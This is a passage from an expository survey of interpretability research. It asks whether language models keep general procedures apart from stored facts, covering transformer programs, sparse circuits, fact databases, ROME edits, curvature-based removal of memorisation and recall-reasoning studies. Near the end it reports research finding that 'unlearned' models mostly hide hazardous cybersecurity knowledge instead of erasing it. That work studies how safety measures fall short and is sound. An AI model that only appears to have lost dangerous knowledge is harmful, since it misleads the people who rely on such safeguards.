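Ayonrinde and Jaburi have given the sceptics' opponents a principle to defend, which they call the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. In the strong version, humans can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence that works by general, explanatory knowledge, up to some level of complexity. In the weak version, they can understand most of it. Ayonrinde and Jaburi assume these humans have plenty of time, good explanations, and aids such as external memory. They don't argue that the principle is true, but they think mechanistic interpretability can succeed only if at least the weak version is.

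The principle is compatible with the information argument, since a list of founding years, however long, is not general knowledge. This makes the principle more plausible but harder to test. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also note that memorised answers and faulty heuristics may explain little about how a network generalises. If researchers fail to interpret a network, a defender of the principle could therefore say that it never contained explanatory knowledge. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also don't define the level of complexity or say how to measure "most".

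They do say that "alien concepts", which a network relies on but nobody can translate into human terms, would count against the principle. It is hard to show that a concept is alien and not just unfamiliar. Failing to find a short description proves little because, as Morris and colleagues mention, no algorithm can compute the length of the shortest description of a given thing. So no number of failed searches would strictly refute an optimist, even though one readable program is enough to refute a sceptic about a particular network.

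A test whose terms both sides accepted beforehand would provide better evidence. Researchers could choose a network that works well on inputs unlike its training examples, so a stored table couldn't explain its success. They could then give people the best available explanation, with ample time and tools, and ask them to predict what the network will do on new inputs. If the people failed and an AI system with the same explanation succeeded, the explanation would probably be sound but contain concepts that people can't understand. In 2019, Lillicrap and Kording wondered whether superhuman systems might understand networks that people can't. If both the people and the AI system failed, a flaw in the explanation would be the more likely cause.

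The small transformers that handled long inputs but were not successfully decompiled would be poor candidates for networks with no short explanation, because the people who trained them already know simple rules for the tasks. A network that plays Go would be a better candidate. The rules of the game fit on a page and the network needs no facts about the outside world, so if its explanation were still too long or too strange for people to use, stored facts such as the founding years of universities could not be the reason.

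## The view that program and data should be kept apart by design

The researchers discussed so far start with a trained network and ask how much of it people can explain. Others think the people who design networks should separate program from data before training starts, as programmers choose to do in ordinary software. Training rewards a network only for its outputs, not for keeping its procedures readable or its facts in one place.

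Some designs restrict the network so that its procedures take the form of readable code or small circuits. Others move facts into a store outside the network, which should reduce how much the weights have to store.

### Transformers that convert to Python

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, restricted a transformer so tightly that a script can convert it to Python after training. They gave each output its own slot, like a named variable, instead of adding the layers' outputs into one running sum. Each part of the network reads only particular slots, which are selected during training. An attention head uses a table that pairs each value at the current position with one value to look for elsewhere, and either copies information from a single matching position or counts the matches. An MLP layer reads a few variables and looks up the result in a table.

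Gradient descent can't directly choose which variable a head reads, because it works by small adjustments and a choice between variables can't be adjusted slightly. During training, the head therefore reads a mixture of the candidate variables. The training program gradually lowers a setting called the temperature until one candidate makes up almost the whole mixture, and that candidate becomes the final choice.

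On five of seven small tasks, such as sorting or reversing a short string, the best programs got more than 99% of output tokens right, but they didn't look like a programmer's work. One sorting program was about 300 lines long, and one of its rules looked for a 1 when filling the early positions and for a 4 when filling the later ones.

The design also worked on some real text. Friedman and colleagues trained a program to find names of people, places and organisations in news articles, and it did somewhat better than a standard transformer trained on the same sentences. The program is separate from its data. A table describes each of 10,000 words by four labels, and a separate rule makes the program more likely to classify a name as a place if the word before it has the label value shared by "at" and "In". Some of the table makes sense, such as the value that covers Australia, France, Spain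 and England, but another value groups "German" with "television" and "newspaper".

Standard transformers did better on most of the algorithmic tasks, by more than 50 percentage points in the hardest setting. Friedman and colleagues mainly blamed training, because it failed to find correct programs that they could write by hand. *Adaptive Transformer Programs* (Lai-Dang, Kang and Son, 2025) changed the attention heads and the way choices harden, and reported higher accuracy from shorter programs. For ranking symbols by frequency, the code shrank from 1,334 lines to 894 while accuracy rose from 76% to 81%. The gain may depend on the set-up, since average accuracy fell from 82% to 65% when *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs* (Lee, Oozeer and Quirke, 2026) tried these changes on the same task.

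Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Weights to Code*, aimed for formulas instead of tables. In their Discrete Transformer, each slot holds one number, attention heads can only copy numbers between positions, and each MLP layer consists of tiny networks with two inputs apiece. After training, a search program looks for a formula that fits each tiny network. For the exclusive-or of two neighbouring bits, the extracted code is full of coefficients such as 3.57 and −0.41, but it simplifies to

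y = x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2

which gives the right answer for all four inputs. The extracted programs were perfect on the test data for 20 of 24 whole-number tasks, and scored between 2% and 99% on the other four. Zhang and colleagues had left out tasks whose rules their formula search couldn't express. They also say that the design deliberately gives up some of a transformer's power. A task that combines information from many positions may need more layers as its inputs get longer.

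None of these methods works on an existing network, whereas Huang and colleagues could decompile transformers that someone had trained in the ordinary way.

### Debugging a learned program

Lee and colleagues provide the best evidence so far that readable code is useful. They trained Friedman-style programs to report how often each symbol in a list occurs. One program was right on every test list, but a checking tool found that it failed on seven copies of the symbol 4, answering 6 instead of 7. The code showed that the program counted the seven copies correctly, but its list of possible answers stopped at 6 because no training example had needed a 7.

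The researchers added examples with larger counts and trained five new networks. All five were right on all 335,922 possible inputs of up to seven symbols. Few results about neural networks cover every possible input, and this one does so only for a very small domain. On a slightly harder task, the same checking tool needed about 100 minutes for inputs of length seven and hadn't finished length eight after eight hours.

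Ranking symbols by frequency was harder to debug. For the list 1, 3, 4, 3, 4, 4, 4 the answer should be 4, 3, 1, but the program gave 4, 4, 1. Lee and colleagues traced the second place in the answer:

| Contribution to the score | Symbol 3 | Symbol 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Everything except one count | 15.894 | 15.797 |
| The count of 4s, which is correct | −8.584 | −1.445 |
| Total | 7.310 | 14.353 |

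The rule that counts the 4s is readable and correct. The error comes from the learned numbers that turn counts into scores, which are ordinary weights that nobody can read as a rule. With more and different training examples and a larger network, the program made the same kind of mistake, returning 4, 1, 1. Each of the two programs has over 2,000 lines and 96 learned parts, and Lee and colleagues say they did not recover the full ranking algorithm from either.

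Replacing a network's mixtures with definite choices can also make it much less accurate. Partway through training, a network for adding numbers got 90.5% of sums entirely right while still using mixtures, but the program extracted from it at that point got 14.2% right.

### Transformers with few connections

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes a looser restriction, which limits how many connections a network has but not what it can compute with them. The networks were trained at OpenAI on Python code. After every training step, the training program sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. Over the first half of training, the share of weights it keeps falls from all of them to about one in 1,000 in the sparsest networks. A neuron that can read from and write to only a few places has little room to spread one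 concept over many of them.

To measure whether this helped, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the network has to choose between two next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that reached a loss of 0.15 with everything outside it frozen at its average activation. That loss roughly means giving the right token a probability of 86%. They measured a circuit's size by counting its connections, meaning its nonzero weights. Across the tasks, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary network that predicted code equally well.

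The circuit for closing a string has nine connections. Suppose that the code contains an opening bracket and a double quotation mark, followed by some text:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the opening token. One is positive for either kind of quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one.
2. At the end of the text, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the position of the opening mark.
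3. The head copies the second neuron's signal from there. A positive value raises the score of a closing double mark, and a negative value raises that of a single one.

Another circuit decides whether a list needs one closing bracket or two. It detects opening brackets, averages that signal over the text so far, and treats a high average as a sign of a list inside a list. Gao and colleagues realised that this method should fail on long lists, where other tokens dilute the average. Nobody had noticed this mistake before, but both the circuit and the complete network made it, and long lists caused the same mistake in ordinary networks of similar ability.

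These are the clearest circuits anyone has taken from a language model, but Gao and colleagues chose them because they looked simple, and each took about a day of a researcher's time. The circuits' parts also have other uses. The four main components of the string circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and this task uses nine of them. Gao and colleagues tested the circuits by freezing everything else at its average, which is the easier kind of test and one they admit is imperfect. They also checked the reverse and found that removing only the circuit badly damages performance on the task.

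Gao and colleagues also took one kind of stored information out of the sparse weights. They gave each network a full table showing how much each token raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. With a vocabulary of 2,048 tokens, the table has about 4.2 million entries, each with an obvious meaning. Without the table, the network would have to use its scarce connections to store which tokens often follow which.

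### The price of readable procedures

One objection is that nobody will build a leading model this way, and Gao and colleagues largely agree. Their sparse networks need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of similar ability, both to train and to run. Better methods could remove some of that extra computation, but some of it comes from the hardware. AI chips are fast because they multiply large blocks of numbers at once, and they can't skip a block when its zeros are scattered among other numbers. On Nvidia's H100, the circuits for block multiplication perform about 989 trillion operations per second, and the rest of the chip about 60 trillion. Gao and colleagues argue that even a chip designed for sparse networks couldn't close the gap, because it would need extra space for wiring.

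Gao and colleagues also could not scale their networks beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable, although making a network wider without adding nonzero weights improved both its predictions and its circuits.

They suggest using sparse networks to study ordinary ones. In a first attempt, they trained a sparse network alongside an ordinary one, with translators at every layer to convert between the two networks' activations. They then changed the sparse network's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the ordinary network, which became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single mark. A second example, about whether a line of code should end in a colon, worked less well. If this approach succeeds on harder behaviour, the large amount of compute that sparse networks need will matter less, because a developer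 could build a sparse partner for one important kind of behaviour, such as deception, and leave the main model as it is. But the result would be an explanation of a second model and, as with transcoders, there would be doubt about whether it describes the first.

### Moving facts into a database

Moving facts out of the weights is much less demanding. RETRO, an early system that DeepMind researchers presented in 2022, searched a huge text collection for passages similar to the current one and fed them to the network through additional attention. But retrieval doesn't stop a network from memorising facts. Feldman, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Co-LMLM* that most retrieval methods leave the knowledge in the weights largely intact.

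Zhao, Zalouk and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training Large Memory Language Models with Internal and External Knowledge*, changed the training itself. They had a language model mark specific facts in about three billion tokens of Wikipedia text and moved 54.6 million of these facts into a database. Each entry links a subject and a relation to a value, for example "Napoleon" and "birth date" to "15 August 1769". They then inserted a database query before each value in the training text. The loss ignores the value, so training rewards the network for writing the query and using the result, but not for predicting Napoleon's birth date.

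The resulting model, with 382 million weights, wrote biographies in which 31.9% of the statements were correct by an automatic measure. The figure was 14.0% for an ordinary model trained on the same text and 34.0% for Llama 2 with 7 billion weights. The two small models did about equally well on tests of general language understanding. Zhao and colleagues made their model forget a fact by deleting the fact's entry.

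Feldman and colleagues replaced the written query with a vector taken from the network's last layer, which the system compares with the vectors stored beside each fact. This let them store any short piece of text, and they built databases of up to 2.2 billion entries. Accuracy rose considerably. The answers are still readable and point to a source document, but the query is now a list of numbers. The more accurate system is harder to explain in this respect, because an auditor could read Zhao and colleagues' queries directly.

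*Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (Cheng, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes Engram, a lookup table that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, has tried inside a model. The last few tokens directly determine which entry the network fetches, without any search. A version with 27 billion weights outperformed a model with the same number of weights and amount of computation, so separate storage was an advantage at this size. But the entries are learned vectors, and Feldman and colleagues count Engram among the memories that people can't directly inspect or edit.

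### Whether the facts leave the weights

A network that can look facts up may learn them anyway. Feldman and colleagues tested this by preventing their model from using its database. The table shows percentage scores for models with about 360 million weights, trained on Wikipedia:

| Model | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Less famous subjects (PopQA) | Completing factual statements (T-REx) | Biographies (FactScore) |
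|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 7.5 | 16.2 | 46.3 | 10.0 |
| With database | 31.4 | 46.5 | 47.4 | 34.2 |
| Database switched off | 6.0 | 13.5 | 27.4 | 18.7 |

On the two sets of questions, the switched-off model did almost as well as the ordinary one, though neither did well. On factual statements, the switched-off model kept more than half of the ordinary model's score. Zhao and colleagues' model kept about three quarters of the score in the same kind of test, and they acknowledge that "some knowledge still remains unremoved".

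A model can earn some of these points without having stored the fact. One test item is to predict the word after "Jaideep Sahni (born 1968) is an Indian", and a model could guess "actor" with no stored information about him. The higher score on biographies may similarly come from vaguer statements, which are easier to get right. But low scores don't prove that a fact is gone. The network was never trained to state the marked facts, so it could hold information that it uses to form a query but has not learned to put into words.

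Facts can also stay in the weights because nobody marked them, since the loss ignores only the marked values and the network learns everything else in the text as usual. Zhao and colleagues deliberately leave general knowledge in the weights, such as the fact that Napoleon had a mother. Lillicrap and Kording's everyday facts about balloons would probably stay there too. Moving names and dates to a database removes the knowledge that is easiest to list, but leaves much of the knowledge that is hard to distinguish from a procedure.

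Even removing all the facts might not make the rest of the network easier to explain. The main experiments on both database models measure accuracy, language ability and forgetting, and do not include an attempt to explain what remains in the weights. Cheng and colleagues report that Engram's table relieves the early layers of reconstructing fixed information, which in effect makes the network deeper and leaves more of it for complex reasoning. This helps performance, but it could also mean longer procedures, which would be harder to explain. A fair test would be to train two networks on the same text, one with a database and one without, divide both into parts by the same method, and compare how many parts each prediction needs.

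### Turning a specification into weights

Some programmers want to keep program and data apart. *Program-as-Weights (PAW)* (Zhang, Hotsko and colleagues, 2025) starts from tasks that people can describe but can't easily write rules for, such as extracting the final answer from a messy piece of reasoning. A developer describes the task in plain English, and a large language model, acting as a compiler, turns the description into a file of a few megabytes that contains some tokens and a set of vectors. A small language model with 0.6 billion weights, the interpreter, reads the file before each input and carries out the task. The interpreter's weights never change, so it can run any number of these files.

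PAW separates program from data more cleanly than most networks do, since each task has its own file and the input arrives separately. Developers can copy a file, keep old versions of it and call it like any other function. They can also compare its behaviour with a written description, which a list of training examples would not allow. But the description covers only what the file is supposed to do. To find out what the file does in a case the description doesn't cover, a developer has to run it.

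## Whether stored facts can be separated from procedures in trained weights

Most language models learned their facts and procedures together, and it is too late to design them with a separate database. To describe such a model as a short program with a long table, someone would have to separate the facts from the procedures after training. Researchers began by looking for where a network stores a fact.

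### Facts as entries in a memory

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2021), Mor Geva and colleagues proposed that this place is the MLP layers, which many researchers call feed-forward layers. A key-value memory is a list of entries. Each entry has a key, which determines when the entry applies, and a value, which comes out when it does. Geva and colleagues treated each neuron as one entry, with its incoming weights as the key k and its outgoing weights as the value v. For an input x, and leaving out biases, the layer computes

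output = ReLU(k₁·x)·v₁ + ReLU(k₂·x)·v₂ + …

The invented Paris neuron fits this description well. Its key matches texts that ask for a capital and are about France, and its value makes "Paris" more likely.

Geva and colleagues sampled neurons from a 16-layer language model and found the training texts that activated each neuron most strongly. People could name patterns in these texts. In the lower layers, the texts often shared a last word. In the upper layers, they more often shared a topic, such as television shows, and the neuron's output weights tended to favour the tokens that came next in those texts.

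The comparison with a memory has limits. A phone book returns one entry, while an MLP layer adds up hundreds, and the sum often favoured a token that no single entry favoured. The formula also holds for any MLP layer, whatever it does, so the exclusive-or network counts as a memory with two entries. Most people would say it contains a rule and no facts.

### Rewriting one fact

In *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), Kevin Meng and colleagues looked for individual facts in a version of GPT-2. They gave the model prompts such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which it completes with "Seattle". They added random noise to the vectors for "The Space Needle" so that the model lost the answer. They then repeated the noisy run many times, each time restoring the original activations at a single layer and position, to see which would bring the answer back. Restoring the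 activations of MLP layers in the middle of the network had a strong effect at the last token of the subject's name.

Meng and colleagues concluded that these layers look up facts about the subject, and they designed a method called ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) to change one fact at a time. Let k be the neuron activations that the subject produces in the chosen layer, W the matrix of the layer's outgoing weights, and v an output that would lead the model to the new answer. ROME replaces W with

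W′ = W + (v − Wk)·rᵀ / (r·k)

For the input k, the added part equals v − Wk, so the new output is exactly v. The output for any other input x gets the same change multiplied by (r·x)/(r·k), so it stays the same when r·x is 0. ROME computes the vector r from k by scaling down the directions that typical inputs use most, which keeps changes to other outputs small. Edited models usually gave the new answer to reworded questions too, and most of their answers about other subjects stayed the same.

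In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Peter Hase and colleagues tested whether the success of these edits confirmed, as it seemed to, that the experiment with noise had found where the facts were. If it did, an edit should work best in the layer that had done most to restore the answer. They compared edit success with restoration for each fact, mainly in GPT-J, and found almost no relationship. Some layers were much better to edit than others, but they were largely the same layers wherever the fact appeared to be.

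An edit may work at almost any layer of a transformer because each layer adds its output to a running sum. Suppose the layers together score "Seattle" 3 points higher than "Portland". An edit at almost any layer that adds 5 points to "Portland" will change the answer, and whatever produced the 3 points may still be in the weights. A successful edit therefore doesn't show that the editor has found the fact, let alone replaced it.

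### Curvature on one text and on many

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025), in *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, used the curvature of the loss to divide the weights by how widely the training text depends on them, rather than looking for individual facts.

Curvature is the rate at which a slope changes. A trained network sits near a low point of the loss, where the slope is close to zero. A small step of size s in some direction, meaning a small change to many weights in fixed proportions, then raises the loss by about

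½ · h · s²

where h is the curvature in that direction. A step of 0.1 raises the loss by 0.5 if the curvature is 100, but only by 0.005 if the curvature is 1. Where curvature is high, the weights have to be almost exactly right. Where it is low, they can change with little effect.

Earlier researchers had found high curvature around memorised examples. A network that reproduces a passage word for word depends on precise values of certain weights, and changing them slightly causes errors. Merullo and colleagues point out that averaging over many texts reverses this pattern, because each memorised text depends on different directions in weight space. Suppose there are 1,000 texts. They all use a certain rule of grammar, and the direction for that rule has a curvature of 1 on each text. Another direction is used only to reproduce one text, and it has a curvature of 50 on that text and 0 on the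 other 999. Averaged over all the texts, the curvature is 1 for the grammar direction and 0.05 for the other.

| Direction | Highest curvature on any one text | Average over 1,000 texts |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that every text uses | 1 | 1 |
| Recitation of a single text | 50 | 0.05 |

On the memorised text, the direction for recitation is 50 times more curved than the direction for the rule, but on average it is 20 times flatter. Removing the directions with the lowest average curvature should therefore remove a lot of recitation and few widely used rules. This doesn't require knowing which texts the network has memorised.

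### Estimating the curvature

Calculating the curvature in every direction would require a table with an entry for each pair of weights. A matrix with 4,000 rows and 10,000 columns has 40 million weights, so its table would have 1.6 quadrillion entries. Merullo and colleagues instead approximate the curvature with K-FAC (Kronecker-factored approximate curvature), which James Martens and Roger Grosse published in 2015 as a way to speed up training.

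K-FAC considers directions of the form uvᵀ, which read along v and write along u, like the rank-one pieces in parameter decomposition. (Lucius Bushnaq worked on both methods.) Let a be the matrix's input at some position in a text, and let g be the gradient there, which backpropagation calculates and which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in the matrix's output. A small change to the matrix along uvᵀ then changes the loss at the rate (u·g)(v·a). The average of the square of this rate is an estimate of the curvature, and K-FAC splits it in two:

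curvature along uvᵀ ≈ average of (u·g)² × average of (v·a)²

The split assumes that the sizes of the two factors are unrelated, which is only roughly true. But it allows both averages to be computed from two much smaller tables, one for the inputs and one for the gradients, with 116 million entries in total in the example. The input table is the same kind that ROME uses to find the directions that typical inputs rely on.

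Merullo and colleagues used about 20 million tokens of text to fill in the tables for each MLP layer's matrices. When calculating g, they took the next token from the model's own predictions, as the theory behind the estimate requires. Standard linear algebra then gives a set of reading directions and a set of writing directions for each matrix, and the matrix is a weighted sum of all pairings between the two sets.

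The edit keeps the pairings with the highest curvature until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, and deletes the rest. For example, suppose the averages are 8 and 2 for two writing directions and 9 and 1 for two reading directions. Multiplying them gives the four pairings curvatures of 72, 18, 8 and 2. If the chosen share is 60%, the edit keeps only the pairing with 72.

### What the edit removed

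Merullo and colleagues ran their main experiments on OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion weights. Its training data is public, so they could check what it had memorised. They collected training passages that the model could continue exactly for 48 tokens after reading the 64 before them. They used half of these passages to choose the settings, and settled on a share of 60% for two matrices in each of three neighbouring layers, out of the model's 32.

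On the other half of the passages, exact recitation fell from 99.9% to 3.4%. The edit also made the model somewhat worse at predicting ordinary text, raising its perplexity from 19.0 to 22.8. Its average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among 19 equally likely tokens before the edit and nearly 23 after it.

Merullo and colleagues compared the curvature edit with an existing method that uses a list of passages to learn which weights to switch off. The existing method reduced recitation of passages like those on its list to 6.0%, but the model could still recite 60% of a set of historical quotations that were not on the list. After the curvature edit, the model could recite 16.1% of those quotations. The directions that the edit deletes therefore seem to be used in reciting many kinds of memorised text.

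Curvature may not have been needed to find these directions. Merullo and colleagues also trimmed the weights with singular value decomposition, a standard technique that doesn't take any text into account. In the 7-billion-weight model, this did about as well as the curvature edit, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. The curvature edit had a clearer advantage in a 1-billion-weight version, where it left 27.7% of the quotations, compared with 39.6% for singular value decomposition.

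An experiment on images gave the cleanest separation. Merullo and colleagues trained an image network on photographs, 10% of which had random labels that it could learn only by memorising. On the randomly labelled photographs, the edit reduced how often the network gave the memorised label from 81.6% to 3.5%, and increased how often it gave the correct one from 10.5% to 66.5%. Accuracy on new photographs rose from 67.0% to 71.7%. The network evidently had a general procedure for recognising objects and had stored exceptions to it, and removing the exceptions let the procedure work.

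### Sheep and sums

Random labels are facts of an extreme kind, since nothing else the network knows is of any use in predicting them. Merullo and colleagues also tested the edited language model on ordinary tasks:

| Kind of task | Share of original score kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the answer in a supplied text | 93–99% |
| Questions answered from memory | 74–86% |
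| Mathematics | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorised text | 3–16% |

Facts suffered more than reasoning, as the theory predicts. Mathematics suffered more than facts, even though most people would call arithmetic a procedure.

In one example from a set of school mathematics questions, the edit left the model's plan and its two multiplications intact but spoiled the final addition. The problem asks for the total number of sheep in three cities: Seattle has 20, Charleston has four times as many as Seattle, and Toulouse has twice as many as Charleston. Before and after the edit, the model wrote the same explanation word for word, saying that Charleston has 80 sheep, Toulouse has 160, and together the cities have 20 + 80 + 160. The original model then gave the correct total of 260, and the edited model gave 220.

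The scores above 100% in logical reasoning don't necessarily show better reasoning, because a model can answer a true-or-false question correctly through faulty steps. Merullo and colleagues give an example of improvement in which the model has to evaluate "False or not (True) and False". The original model answered True, and the edited model gave the correct answer, False. But the edited model made two mistakes on the way. It combined the terms around "or" before those around "and", contrary to the order it had just stated, and it took "False or not (True)" to be true.

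### A scale without a dividing line

The curvature ranking is a continuous scale with no marked boundary between facts and procedures. The 60% setting came from trying several values and choosing one that removed recitation without doing too much other damage.

Facts fall at different points along the scale. Merullo and colleagues tested 26 kinds of fact, arranged roughly by how common they are in training text. Accuracy on common ones, such as a country's largest city, changed by only a few percentage points. Accuracy in naming a company's chief executive, one of the rarest kinds, fell by 78%. We would expect this pattern from average curvature. In the example with 1,000 texts, a fact that 200 texts need, with a curvature of 5 on each, has an average of 1, the same as the rule of grammar. A rule that only one text needs would have an average like that of a memorised passage.

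Average curvature therefore measures how much of the training text depends on a direction, and how strongly. This is close to the distinction between a procedure and a stored fact. But when programmers call something a rule, they usually mean that it would give the right answer for inputs nobody has tried, even if it is rarely used, like a tax rule that applies to only three people.

Merullo and colleagues suggest that arithmetic could be low on the scale because a model of this size has memorised many sums, or because exact calculation needs directions that other text seldom uses. The bag of heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues described would probably fit this result, since most of its neurons apply to a narrow range of sums. However, Merullo and colleagues accept that the deleted directions could also contain a precise mechanism like the dials that Kantamneni and Tegmark described,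 so the curvature results don't settle how language models add.

Even before the edit, simple sums made more use of the flat directions, relative to the curved ones, than ordinary text did. So arithmetic probably doesn't suffer only because a slightly wrong answer gets no credit, which could make it sensitive to any damage.

The results only partly support describing a model as a program and a table. The weights contain something like a division between general and particular, and researchers can find it without labels. But a cutoff at 60% would assign much of addition to the table and some facts about capital cities to the program.

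### Separate parts for recall and reasoning

Other researchers have started from the tasks and looked for parts of a network that serve only recall or only reasoning. Fartale, Kattamuri and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling Recall and Reasoning in Transformer Models*, wrote 30 recall questions and 30 reasoning questions, and recorded the activity of Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on both. Some of the reasoning questions came from linguistics competitions. For example, the model might see a few Chickasaw sentences with English translations and have to work out enough grammar to translate another.

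They then disabled the layers, heads and neurons that had been more active in one kind of task than in the other. Disabling the parts associated with recall reduced recall by 15% and reasoning by 2%. Disabling the parts associated with reasoning reduced reasoning by 14% and recall by 3%. Disabling the same number of parts at random reduced each by about 2%.

One would expect this pattern if recall and reasoning used partly different components, but the evidence is weak. With 30 questions of each kind, a 15% drop is four or five answers. Most recall also survived the loss of the parts supposedly responsible for it. Fartale and colleagues place recall in the early layers and reasoning in the late ones. But when they repeated the analysis on different subsets of the questions, only layers 1, 2 and 18 of the 28 came out consistently as reasoning layers, while layers 17, 19 and 25 came out as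 recall layers. They also write that the pattern holds across three model families, although the set-up they describe uses only one.

A simpler possibility is that a single direction in the activations separates facts from procedures. In *Beyond Fixed Directions*, Nabi (2026) tested this on Qwen3-0.6B, a small open model, using 200 mathematics problems and 200 factual questions of similar length. Nabi averaged the model's activations for each group, took the difference between the averages as the direction, and classified each question by how far its activations pointed that way. In the best layer, this method classified 99.75% of the questions correctly, as many as a classifier that could use all 1,024 dimensions of the activations.

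Nabi then examined a version of the same model that had received further training, with rewards for solving mathematics problems correctly. A single direction again separated the groups almost perfectly, but the direction had changed. The cosine between the old and new directions, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for directions at right angles, averaged 0.453 across the layers (an angle of about 63 degrees) and was as low as 0.17 in one of the middle layers. Part of the original direction survived, since two random directions in 1,024 dimensions would nearly always be close to a right angle. Still, anyone who finds such a direction in one version of a model would have to find it again after each round of training.

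It is also doubtful that the direction has much to do with reasoning. A program that used only the words in each question could tell the mathematics problems from the trivia questions 96% of the time. The two groups use different vocabulary, and the direction may partly reflect that. Nabi therefore describes the direction as separating these two groups of questions, not as a reasoning mechanism.

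Even a direction that responded only to reasoning would not show that a model stores its facts and procedures in different weights, because the model could distinguish reasoning from recall and still use the same weights for both. The grouping is also disputable. Nabi counts the school mathematics problems in GSM8K as reasoning, but the curvature edit affected only part of the work involved in one of them, the sheep problem. If a single problem uses both general and narrowly used weights, sorting whole problems into two groups can't separate the two kinds of weights.

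### Errors stored on top of a rule

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, avoided this difficulty by deciding in advance which answers a network would have to memorise. They trained small transformers on 40,000 examples of four-digit addition, and replaced the correct answer with a random wrong one in 5% of them. For example, they gave 3012 + 2473 the answer 7143 instead of 5485. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the correct digit in the same position, so correct addition couldn't produce any of its digits.

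The networks learned to add before they memorised the errors in their training data. After 4,000 training steps, they correctly answered nearly all the sums that had wrong answers in the data, although they had never seen the correct answers to those sums. They began to reproduce the wrong answers only after about 5,000 steps. By the end, they had memorised almost all the errors and could still add new pairs of numbers almost perfectly.

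A network could do this by recognising a memorised sum and skipping the addition. To test this, Du and colleagues took the running sum after each layer and converted it into a prediction of the answer's first digit, as if that layer were the last. For the memorised sums, the prediction one layer before the end was the correct digit in about half the cases and the memorised wrong digit in about a tenth. After the final layer, it was almost always the wrong digit. The network was evidently still doing the addition, then overriding the result.

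In a second task, networks learned invented facts about people and then answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" To work out the answer, a network has to identify Adam's mentor, Drew, and then Drew's crush. Reciting a memorised wrong answer doesn't require identifying Drew. But when Du and colleagues removed the information about the intermediate person, such as Drew, from the activations, the networks also became worse at giving the memorised answers. The circuits for reasoning were largely contained in the circuits for memorised answers.

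In these networks, the memorized answers depend on the procedure, which works without them. This could explain why Merullo and colleagues could remove random labels from an image network and find correct ones underneath. It also means that nobody could interpret the memorized answers on their own. In the addition networks, neurons in the later layers store an error by slightly shifting patterns they already use for adding, so what they store is a change to the rule's result.

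These networks are tiny, and the items they store are wrong answers to questions that a rule would otherwise answer correctly. No rule predicts who runs a particular company, so a network storing that fact has no correct computation to build on. But recalling the fact might still rely on more general knowledge, and a study from November 2026 found signs of this in a full-sized language model.

### Facts made of shared parts

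Shone and Dunlap also examined how a model recalls facts, and found that they usually had to change many neurons to make it get a fact wrong. According to 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report on the research, 15 of the 18 facts they tested each took between 44 and 273 neurons to remove. That is a tiny share of the model's neurons, which number about 460,000, but far more than one neuron per fact.

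When Shone and Dunlap intervened on the neurons involved in one fact, that Gabriel García Márquez wrote *One Hundred Years of Solitude*, the model named Jorge Luis Borges, another famous Latin American writer. The remaining neurons apparently still supplied "Latin American" and "writer", and the model gave an answer that fitted both. The model uses this knowledge to answer questions about many authors, so part of what looks like one stored fact is shared with others. Arora and colleagues similarly found small sets of neurons that carry out a single step, such as going from a city to its state. This step contains many facts, but the model applies it to different cities, as it would a procedure.

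If a fact consists of readable concepts, people can still follow how a model recalls it, even if the fact isn't stored separately. Editing is harder because facts can share neurons. Deleting the neuron that adds "John" to remove knowledge of the password cracker will also affect knowledge of the Gospel writer.

### Facts that remain after unlearning

Unlearning is further training meant to make a model lose chosen knowledge, usually because that knowledge is dangerous or private. If stored facts were easy to separate from everything else, unlearning should be able to delete them and leave the rest alone. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that other researchers had trained to unlearn hazardous knowledge about cybersecurity. They concluded that most of the methods they tested appear to hide the knowledge instead of removing it.

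Some of these models scored little better than chance on a multiple-choice test. But 新智元 reports that 14 of the 23 still ranked the correct answer above the alternatives on most of the questions they could answer before. The low scores, like a successful ROME edit, show a change in behaviour, but in most cases the facts were still there.

This doesn't prove that removal is impossible. Training that penalises certain answers favours whichever change stops them soonest, and blocking a fact may take a smaller change to the weights than erasing it. The other nine models did not show this sign of remaining knowledge, though they may hold it in a form that this test misses. Merullo and colleagues do not claim that their own edit removes memories completely, and they expect that some memorised text would return if the model were trained further.

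A more direct approach is to find the weights that hold a concept and change only those. *Precise In-Parameter Concept Erasure in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that disentangles a model's parameters, edits the ones related to a concept such as Harry Potter, and puts the edited parameters back into the model. Anyone using such a method has to decide what belongs to the concept, since erasing Harry Potter should presumably leave facts about boarding schools and King's Cross station intact.

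## Whether a network has one correct explanation

Separating a network's procedures from its facts assumes that the network has definite procedures. But two groups of researchers can study the same network and describe different procedures that both pass the usual tests. Sometimes the descriptions are compatible, as with the neuron that can be described both as a heuristic for sums ending in 5 and as a reader of a dial. If the descriptions conflict, either at least one of them is wrong or the network has no single correct explanation.

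### Matching the steps as well as the outputs

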